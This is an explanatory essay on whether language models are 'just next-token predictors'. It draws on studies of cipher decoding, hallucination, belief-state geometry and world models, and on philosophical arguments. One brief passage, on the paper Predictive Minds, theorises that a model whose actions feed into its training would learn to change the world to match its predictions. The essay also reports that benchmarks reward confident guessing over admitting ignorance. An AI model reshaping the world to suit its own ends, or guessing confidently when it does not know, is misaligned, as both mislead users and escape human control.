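For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message but the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. For a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for several messages, and the second can change which is most likely. In one sentence, GPT-4 decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose the coded letters fitted "Annathon" fifty times better under the network's imperfect version of the cipher, but "Annabeth" was two hundred times more likely as text. The wrong name would then be four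 times as likely as the right one.

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short fixed procedure would solve. They built three sets of sentences. The first had 100 likely sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third shuffled the words of the second, giving "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Handling the sentences letter by letter takes much the same steps in all three sets. To check that the models could handle letters, the researchers also had them spell a thousand words, and both scored above 99%.

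They varied the tasks as well. Decoding rot-2, which shifts letters by two places, is no harder than decoding rot-13, but rot-13 is about sixty times more common online. Similarly, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is not a standard conversion. For the input 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the first formula but gave 457.6 for the second, where the answer is 490.2.

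A year later the same researchers repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and wrote a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracies from both studies.

| Task and what varied | Model | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher: likelihood of the answer | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
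| Reversing a list of words: likelihood of the answer | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin: usual or rare rules | GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13: likelihood of the input | GPT-4 | 21% | 11% |
| Decoding a cipher: likelihood of the answer | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |
| Acronyms: from first or second letters | o1-preview | 100% | 99.9% |

After reasoning training, o1-preview still did better when the correct answer was likely than when it was unlikely, although it often scored higher than the earlier models. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show the gap. They made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", and o1-preview then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical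 order. On acronyms, where its accuracy was nearly perfect either way, it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages don't indicate what a model would score now. The results do show that the influence of pretraining can persist after the training objective changes, and that it can shift from causing wrong answers to requiring extra effort. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full account has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. They claim only that some things are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them.

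The evidence that the objective itself shapes this behaviour is uneven. Almost any learner would do better on common tasks, and a person who had practised only rot-13 would also be slow at rot-2, so that effect may reflect the training data more than the objective. The pull towards likely answers is more specific evidence. When GPT-4 failed to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with little relation to the code. A system that applied the shift and sometimes got a letter wrong would produce misspellings. But McCoy and colleagues had no comparison model trained on the same text with a different objective, so they inferred the cause from successful predictions and did not isolate it.

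### Why prediction produces some falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born.

The prediction loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in text. People who write about someone's birthday almost always give a date rather than write "I don't know". For a person whose birthday was not in the training data, the best-scoring prediction therefore spreads nearly all its probability over the 365 dates. Sampling from that prediction almost always gives a specific date, which is almost certainly wrong. This happens even if every sentence in the training data is true.

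To turn this into a general result, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a yes-or-no test. The test contains equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. The model's answer is "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × test error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap.

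For the unknown birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others, so the test error is close to one half, and doubling it gives nearly 1. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the next term subtracts less than one percentage point. The calibration gap is the difference between the share of the model's own output that it assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of real text that it does. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because gradient descent tends to scale those probabilities up or down when doing so would reduce the loss. The model's error rate on such birthdays is therefore close to 100%.

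The result also gives a rough error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appeared only once to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that recur in the training data, or on systematic tasks such as arithmetic. The journal version of the later work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), extends this finding to grammar.

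This supports the slogan less than it may seem to. The proof covers any model fitted closely to the distribution of text, whether or not it works word by word. It also applies only to base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations in finished chatbots mainly to how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Someone who attributes a chatbot's false statement to "just predicting the next token" may therefore be blaming the wrong stage of training.

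### An ultimate explanation

McCoy and colleagues compare their method to the study of birds that store food. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memory. In experiments, they do better than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. This is an ultimate explanation in Mayr's sense. It helps biologists decide where to look for an ability, but it doesn't explain how a nutcracker's brain records where the seeds are.

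The objective explains the cipher results in the same way. One network might decode every letter, with some noise, and then settle on the likeliest words that roughly fit. Another might decode the opening words and make up a plausible ending. Both would do better on likely sentences, and training would have favoured both. McCoy and colleagues say that they use Bayes' rule to describe the problem the model has to solve, and they do not claim that the model computes the rule's two factors. Researchers have now done many experiments on the internal parts of such models to find out what they do compute.

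## The view that next-token prediction describes the training and not the mechanism

Critics of the slogan usually accept that developers train language models to predict the next token, and that this training affects what the models do, for example by making them favour likely answers. They object to the word "just" because, in their view, next-token prediction describes how a model was trained but explains little about how it turns an input into an output.

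### Nested loops

The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Alexander describes the human brain as the product of nested optimisation loops. In the outer loop, evolution optimised the genome for survival and reproduction. The genome can't include things particular to one person or culture, such as the face of one's mother or a language's vocabulary, and it has too little space to justify including much else, such as how to walk. Evolution instead gave people ways to learn from experience, which form the inner loop. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps predicting its next sensation and adjusts its connections towards whatever would have predicted it better.

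| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | AI companies, seeking profit |
| Inner loop | Learning to predict the next sensation | Learning to predict the next token |
| What the loops build | Knowledge and ways of thinking | Knowledge and methods learned from text |
| Physical workings | Neurons and synapses | Weights and arithmetic |

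Knowing about tigers is the best way to predict what you will see and feel when you meet one, so a brain that learns by prediction ends up knowing about tigers. A child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Years later, that person does a sum by carrying the one, without thinking about predictions or having children. Alexander argues that a language model's calculations need not be about likely tokens either, and cites the odd geometry that Anthropic's researchers found when studying how Claude decides where to break a line.

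Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off" because it mixes two levels. Evolution corresponds to the AI company, so calling humans just reproduction machines is like calling language models just profit machines. The human counterpart of next-token prediction is learning to predict sensations. Alexander keeps the evolutionary comparison because it is easier to explain to people who have never heard that brains might learn by prediction.

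The comparison with evolution and human fitness is enough to show that an objective need not be the mechanism it produces, and it requires no theory of the brain. Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that wherever a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a next-sensation predictor. If that is true, anyone who dismisses models as mere predictors has to dismiss people too. This claim depends on the brain learning by prediction.

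### How well established predictive processing is

Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by more than fifty neuroscientists, describe predictive processing as a "broad family of theories" in which the brain uses an internal model to predict its inputs. They use "predictive coding" for the hierarchical member of the family, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions down, and lower areas compare them with the incoming signal and send the errors back up. They call the theory prominent, but say that researchers are still working out which layers, cell types or parts of cells make the predictions and compute the errors. Much of the review proposes experiments to find out.

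The evidence is also hard to interpret. In a standard experiment, a person or animal hears three identical tones and then a different one, and the brain responds strongly to the odd tone. That may show a failed prediction, or it may only show that neurons respond less to a tone as it repeats and strongly to a new one. A stricter test repeats the whole four-tone pattern until the odd ending is expected, then plays four identical tones. The surprising tone is then a repeat, so the weakened response to repetition would not produce a strong response to it.

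Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, had ten language models score how far 31 studies agreed with three claims of predictive processing. Average agreement was lower for the harder version than for the simple one on all three claims, and lowest for the claim that error signals occur throughout the brain. Even the positive averages somewhat overstate support for the theory, because the 31 studies include theoretical papers that helped to propose these claims. The study that departed furthest from the others was an experiment by Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2025) explains that they recorded neurons directly in several species because brain imaging and scalp recordings could not reliably distinguish between feedback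 from higher areas and computation within an area.

Predictive coding is a leading hypothesis about the brain, though Alexander states it with more confidence than the review does. It also fits the argument less well than the table suggests. According to Aizenbud and colleagues, a prediction error quickly changes the brain's current picture of its surroundings and slowly changes the connections between neurons. Only the slow change resembles training. When a chatbot answers a question, nothing compares its predicted token with a true one, because only the training program makes that comparison. If the theory is right, "predicts its next input" describes part of the brain's mechanism as well as its learning, which makes the brain a more literal predictor than a trained language model.

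Experiments with surprising tones mostly test for predictive signals in the brain, and finding them would not show that the brain learned by prediction. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) reports prediction in recurrent neural networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) that were trained on perception. The slogan "just predicting the next token" infers a mechanism from a training objective, and inferring a prediction objective from predictive activity would be the same mistake in reverse.

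If predictive coding is wrong, the claim that people and models are alike in this respect fails, but the narrower point about objectives and mechanisms still holds. Even if predictive coding is right, it doesn't follow that a model thinks as a person does. A child learns from sights, sounds and the results of its own actions, while a model in pretraining learns from text that it cannot affect, so the two could learn very different things from similar objectives. The levels argument doesn't support Alexander's claim that the inside of an AI's thoughts "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". It does support the weaker claim that "just a next token predictor" is no help in deciding whether a system is intelligent, which one commenter at Astral Codex Ten said was all the essay meant.

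### Play-Doh and WD-40

The philosophers Grzankowski and colleagues, who distinguish predicting from parroting, ask why we shouldn't call a language model just a number cruncher if we call it just a next-token predictor. Everything inside it is arithmetic, after all. They think hardly anyone says this because developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens, which gave it a function. But if so, further adjustment can give it another function.

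Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to Play-Doh, because developers go on to train the models to answer questions and give advice after pretraining. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds, so it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem to have left the basic product much as it was, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". Their comparison of language models to Play-Doh depends on the later training really optimising for something other than the next token.

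If it does, the argument explains what a chatbot is for by its history. This is an ultimate explanation in Mayr's sense, and it does not settle what the mechanism is. The argument also has an odd consequence for base models, which have had no later training. It implies that a base model is just a next-token predictor even if people use it to translate, and that a short course of fine-tuning would make it something more, though most of the computation inside might stay the same.

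Something whose function is just to do one thing may still be able to do others. WD-40's function is just to displace water, but it also lubricates hinges. Likewise, a base model's function could be just to predict the next token, and the model could still add. Grzankowski and colleagues say that if models were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat. This concedes too much to their opponents, because a system can be dangerous through abilities that nobody designed it to have.

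### Baseball, baking and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can correctly answer who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so the difference must be explained by something else. The paper's authors call this further part of the explanation "token network mapping". On their account, each model has learned a web of associations among tokens, and this web holds the structure that makes a string of words into a sentence and a string of sentences into an answer.

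They compare the slogan to the gene's-eye view of evolution, made famous by the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread extra copies of themselves in ways that damage the genome they belong to. To understand this conflict, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the gene. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the things that get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success or failure in the world determines which replicators spread. Tokens are like replicators, and describing how a model produces them one by one leaves out the organisation of the whole.

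Grzankowski and colleagues support the comparison with a formal likeness between selection and a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose a learner gives responses A and B ten points each, picks between them in proportion to their points, and adds a point to a response whenever it succeeds. After ten successes for A and none for B, the points stand at 20 to 10, and the learner picks A two times in three. The arithmetic is the same for a population with ten individuals of type A and ten of type B. If each A leaves two offspring like itself and each B leaves one, the next generation has 20 of type A and 10 of type B. The likeness fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, though, because in pretraining the text supplies the right token, and the model doesn't try one out and get scored on it.

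A defender of the slogan can easily reply that, in the baseball case, one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking. The objective and the training data together explain the difference, without any claim about what is inside the models. A harder test would use two networks trained with the same objective on the same text, such as one that memorised "Nine plus nine makes eighteen" and one that learned to add. Only the second could do a new sum, and the explanation for that would have to be inside the networks.

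A web of associations among tokens is also compatible with the view that models are stochastic parrots, which holds that they work from how words tend to combine. Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning, and call the structure models learn syntactic and "(possibly) semantic".

### Hammers and strings

Millière and Buckner, in their 2024 introduction to the philosophy of language models, called the general mistake the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because one can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Their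 2026 book, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describes a narrower version of the fallacy, aimed at the slogan "just predicting the next token". In this version, people argue that because developers pretrain models to reduce prediction error, models only predict tokens and so can't reason. This argument ignores later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

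The two versions cover different errors. Hammers and neurons are parts of the system, described at a lower level, while a training objective isn't part of the system. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the method it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical process that carries out the method (the implementation level). Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, places next-token prediction at the computational level. Multiplying matrices belongs near the implementation level. So "just predicting" and "just multiplying matrices" both leave out the method, the first because it describes only the problem and the second because it describes only low-level operations. Two programs can sort the same list of names on the same chip by different methods. One repeatedly picks out the earliest name left, and the other sorts each half and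 merges the halves.

A simple description of a system is sometimes enough to show that it can't do something. A pianist can't make a held note swell, as a violinist can, because the hammer has already struck the string and fallen back. Millière and Buckner accept arguments of this form if they come with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable. Some results about language models meet that standard. In the 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner cite proofs of what transformers, the standard design for language models, can compute under various constraints. Some problems need many steps in a fixed order, and a transformer can't solve them in a single pass, though it may be able to if it writes out intermediate steps. These proofs rest on the architecture and how people run it, not on the training objective.

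*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a training-based explanation would have to meet two conditions to make talk of reasoning superfluous. It would have to compete with the claim that the model reasons, so that we could not accept both, and it would have to be the better explanation. "It learned to predict the next token" generally doesn't compete with that claim. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both next-token prediction and arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and logic. Learning to predict text might partly consist of learning to do arithmetic and logic.

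The explanation "it predicted the next token" is also uninformative. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that Anne moved while Sally was out of the room. A model that passes may have matched a familiar story, or it may be able to keep track of what people believe, and the explanation is true in both cases. Only the two specific hypotheses predict whether the model will pass when an experimenter changes the story. *Deflating Deflationism* goes a little far in calling such explanations trivial, because McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict which sentences GPT-4 would have trouble decoding.

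*Deflating Deflationism* allows that the training explanation does compete in one case. Models learn from text full of people describing their feelings, so a model would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its reports of experience are therefore poor evidence that it has experiences. This argument is sound. It relies on the content of the training text and on how easily a model without feelings could produce the same words, and it makes no claim about a mechanism.

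### The deflationist's reply

Deflationists, who deny that language models have minds, can accept nearly all of this without changing their view, because refuting a bad argument against understanding doesn't show that models understand. They can stop saying "it's just a next-token predictor" and still think that models don't understand because they have no senses or because they fail when a familiar problem changes slightly.

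Whether blocking the argument matters depends on what one believed beforehand. *Deflating Deflationism* treats coherent, knowledgeable conversation as evidence of a mind, which we should accept unless something undercuts it. If a lawyer's attack on a witness's character fails, the testimony regains the weight it had before, which may not have been much. For someone who thinks that any system trained on so much human writing would talk fluently, with or without a mind, fluent conversation was never evidence of one. That position is well supported for feelings, since a model trained on human writing would talk about them whether or not it had them, but it is weaker for abilities. Getting new sums right is most of what we mean by being able to add, so a model that does this has shown an ability that fluent talk about arithmetic would not show.

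Whether a language model reasons or has beliefs also depends on what those words require. Some philosophers say that a reasoner has to take the premises as supporting the conclusion, and Millière and Buckner find the case that language models reason in this sense tenuous. Others require only procedures that work the same way whatever the subject matter, and Millière and Buckner find the evidence for reasoning of this kind increasingly suggestive. *Deflating Deflationism* defends the similarly limited conclusion that we may sometimes ascribe beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but it is much more cautious about consciousness.

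Critics of the slogan can't treat the training objective as irrelevant to meaning, either. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. To say the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we need a reason to count the state as being about flies, rather than about flies or bees. Many philosophers say the reason is that selection kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies. On this view, a network's training helps determine what its internal states are about. Millière and Buckner think next-token prediction seems, on the face of it, the wrong objective for giving a state the job of tracking anything outside the text. Millière and the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that fine-tuning on human preferences can give states that job, because it favours states that help a model give factually accurate answers.

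## What a perfect predictor would have to compute

Predicting a text very well may require understanding whatever produced it. Some people therefore think next-token prediction calls for something deep, although those who use the slogan take the objective as a sign that language models are shallow. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument for depth in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel suggested that a system trained to predict people could match them but not surpass them, Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that people write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out. One could then ask it what a person with far greater insight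 than anyone alive would do. Sutskever expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree".

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), against people who said that a model trained on human text could not become more capable than the people who wrote the text. He argued that predicting text can require abilities that writing it did not. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8051. Predicting what follows "8051" requires factoring it, which is harder, and for large enough primes no known method is practical.

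Yudkowsky used the factoring example only to show that predicting text can require more than human ability, and he did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers. The same is true of much ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists themselves may not have foreseen. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the network has to predict immediately. When people make mistakes, the training objective rewards predicting which mistakes they will make, which takes more skill than making them.

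Commenters raised objections to the post, some of them sound. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. One commenter answered that brains may also learn by predicting their input, and that predicting every signal from a retina perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the whole internet perfectly. The post had compared perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary performance at being a human. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to refute the claim that training on human text caps a model at human level, and it does refute that claim. Another commenter pointed out that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument concerns only what developers train them to do.

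### The lowest possible loss

We can state the argument exactly. Take some context, meaning everything the predictor has seen so far. Let p be the probability with which the source produces each possible next token, and q the probability that the model gives it. The loss on a token is −log q, so the average loss in that context is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source. It measures how uncertain the next token is to someone who knows the source perfectly, and no model can reduce it. The second term is the divergence of the model from the source. It is zero when q equals p for every token and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities.

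For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip (using base-2 logarithms), which is the minimum average loss. Someone who forecasts heads at 80% has an average loss of 0.522 bits, even though they always favor the likelier side. The extra 0.053 bits is the divergence.

The result also applies to sequences, because the average loss over a long text is the average over its contexts. It covers only contexts that the source produces, so two models could both have the lowest possible loss and disagree completely about a context that never occurs. Even a perfect predictor can be uncertain. If the earlier text doesn't settle how an experiment came out, the best forecast spreads its probability over the possible results, as with the unknown birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied. But a number completely determines its prime factors, so when the number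 is already on the page, the entropy of the list of factors is zero, and a predictor that hasn't found them has a loss above the minimum.

### Two coins

A small example shows why good prediction can require a model of something hidden. A source picks one of two coins at random and then flips it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The predictor sees the result of each flip but not which coin was picked.

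Before the first flip, the best forecast of heads is 50%. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the heads-heavy one by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After two heads the odds are 81 to 1, so the probability of the heads-heavy coin is about 98.8%. The best forecast of heads is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 89%.

No token identifies the coin, but the best forecast always equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy one, so that probability can be calculated from the forecast. A predictor that gives the right forecast after every sequence must therefore, in effect, keep track of how likely each coin is. This is a small example of Sutskever's argument, with the coin as the underlying reality.

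As the flips accumulate, the perfect predictor becomes nearly certain of the coin's bias, and its loss approaches 0.469 bits per flip. A predictor that ignores the history and always assigns 50% has a loss of 1 bit per flip. Many rules have losses between these two, including those that make the best possible forecast from only the last few flips.

| Flips the forecast uses | Average loss, bits per flip |
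|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| The last one | 0.680 |
| The last two | 0.589 |
| The last three | 0.529 |
| The last five | 0.487 |
| The whole sequence, in the long run | 0.469 |

The three-flip rule gets 89% of the available improvement over ignoring the history, but it never settles on which coin is being flipped. Even after a thousand flips that came up 90% heads, it would give heads only an 18% chance if two of the last three were tails. With the heads-heavy coin, tails outnumber heads in the last three flips about 2.8% of the time, so these errors have little effect on its average performance.

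The rule's errors matter more when it generates a sequence of its own. Eventually it will produce two tails close together, forecast more tails, and pass from a long run of mostly heads to a long run of mostly tails, which the source never does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributed a similar objection to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that each token a language model samples takes it a little further from the human text it learned to predict, so its errors compound. A perfect predictor would not have this problem, because its samples would follow the same probabilities as the source. How serious the problem is for an imperfect predictor depends on which errors it makes and whether it can recover from them, and we can't learn either from its average loss.

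### What low loss leaves open

The argument about perfect prediction is valid, but people usually want a conclusion about real networks, which are not perfect predictors. They have a limited size, learn from limited data and do a fixed amount of computation for each token. One of Yudkowsky's commenters remarked that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would minimize its loss. Another saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict nearly perfectly. For example, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 had trouble with ciphers, whereas a perfect predictor of coded messages followed by their solutions would decode them correctly.

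Gradient descent reduces average loss, so it gives little weight to an ability that rarely improves predictions. Suppose one token in a million is a prime factor, and a network that can't factor loses 10 bits on each of them. Its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token. A network must be able to factor to reach the minimum loss, but it can come extremely close without that ability. But the many small gains available across the internet could add up to a great deal of general ability, so Sutskever's claim is plausible as a claim about the direction in which training pushes a network. Training for better prediction pushes a network to model what produces text, but it pushes harder for some parts of the world than for others.

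We couldn't tell from even exact predictions how the network computes them. One program could update the probability of each coin after every flip. Another could keep a running count of heads minus tails and use a formula to convert it into a forecast. Both would make the same forecasts and so have the same losses.

Knowing a network's design somewhat narrows down what it must compute to predict perfectly. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden concepts such as topic or sentiment generate text. They prove that, under certain conditions, the numbers a language model computes just before its output are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. The proof uses the fact that a language model's last step is a softmax over dot products, so the right output probabilities constrain what goes into that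 step. It assumes that the text nearly determines the concepts, and that the model has enough data, an expressive enough network and successful training for its predictions to match the true probabilities. It is an open question whether real models come close to these conditions, and the theorem doesn't determine what the earlier layers compute.

Reaching the minimum loss does not determine a system's goal either. A system could forecast the coins perfectly because it contains only a counter, or because it pursues some further aim that accurate forecasts serve. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) takes the possibility of a goal more seriously, starting from active inference, a theory on which animals reduce prediction error both by improving their predictions and by changing the world to fit them. The paper argues that language models already affect the world through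 their users and the text they publish, but barely perceive the results, because a new model trains only about once a year. It expects that if developers let a model's actions feed quickly into its training, the model would learn to make the world more like its predictions. This is a theoretical prediction, not an experimental result, and it depends on a feedback loop that ordinary pretraining lacks, since a network cannot lower its loss on a fixed text by changing the text.

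### Belief states inside transformers

Researchers can test what trained networks do by training a network to predict sources with hidden states, as in the coin example, and looking inside it. The important quantity is the belief state, which for these sources is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it more generally as a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future.

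A belief state can contain more than the forecast for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After 01, the next digit must be the random one. After 10, the predictor could be at either of two points in the cycle, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that digit turns out to be 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that had merged the two cases because their forecasts matched could not get both of these right.

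A recurrent network, which carries only a summary forward, must therefore keep the distinction to predict perfectly. A transformer can look back at the earlier digits, so the theory's implications for it are much less obvious, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. They trained small transformers to find out. Their first source, called Mess3, had three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Together, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for this pattern in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer carries for each token and that every layer adds to. A two-dimensional projection of the final 64 numbers reproduced the fractal.

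The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal is not an artifact of the method. But Mess3 is a weak test of the larger claim. Its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only the next-token probabilities would produce the same pattern.

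The second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these states as the transformer represented them. The true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in those distances (an R² of 0.95), and the next-token probabilities for 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the numbers from all the layers.

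Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts the same source perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear pattern, though gradient descent tends to find it. Shai and colleagues studied sources with three to five hidden states and did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

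When training data come from an artificial source, researchers know the source's entropy and can measure exactly how far a network is from perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. Their loss kept falling towards the perfect predictor's, and the error in recovering the belief states from inside the networks fell too. This doesn't show that more accurate belief states caused the better predictions. In a single run of 100 million steps, the belief error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot represent the exact probabilities, so it may settle on something close to them.

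Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models rather than toy networks, the largest with about nine billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a source with hidden states, and the model had to infer the pattern from the prompt alone. They used 40 such sources, 30 of them newly designed and therefore unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the models' activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

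The forecasts were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues analysed most closely, typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses the last four or so letters (medians of 3.4 to 4.7 across the four families of sources). This resembles the three-flip rule, except that the regression found richer information inside the model than the model's output seemed to use. In most cases, a simple readout from an intermediate layer predicted better than the final output.

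Balcells and colleagues then changed the activity at the last ten letters to match a different belief state. In the later layers, this moved the forecasts towards those that the new belief implied, while substituting a random belief did not. This is better evidence than regression alone that the model uses the information. But a belief state includes the next forecast, and that part might account for the whole effect. It is unresolved whether the rest affects later predictions. The models could also learn these sources well, so it is unclear how common such representations are.

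### Board games and street maps

Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a similar case with a more familiar hidden state, the board in the two-player game Othello. They trained transformers on transcripts that list the squares where the players moved but never show the eight-by-eight board. Even so, the networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and the researchers could recover the state of the board from the networks' activity.

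In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask whether such results show that a network has learned the rules of its world. They prove that if a model always allows exactly the legal next tokens, it has learned which whole sequences are legal. But a model can be right almost every time without having come close to learning the rules. For example, suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand rows high, until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever the state of the board, proposes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

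They therefore designed stricter tests. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The other checks whether the continuations it allows differ in the right way after sequences that lead to different states. They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that allowed for varying traffic, and others on random walks. All the models almost always predicted legal turns.

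| Training routes | Score for treating the same state alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time, but it mostly failed after detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained physically impossible streets. They then introduced errors at the same rate into directions from the true map. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone do not explain the model's impossible streets.

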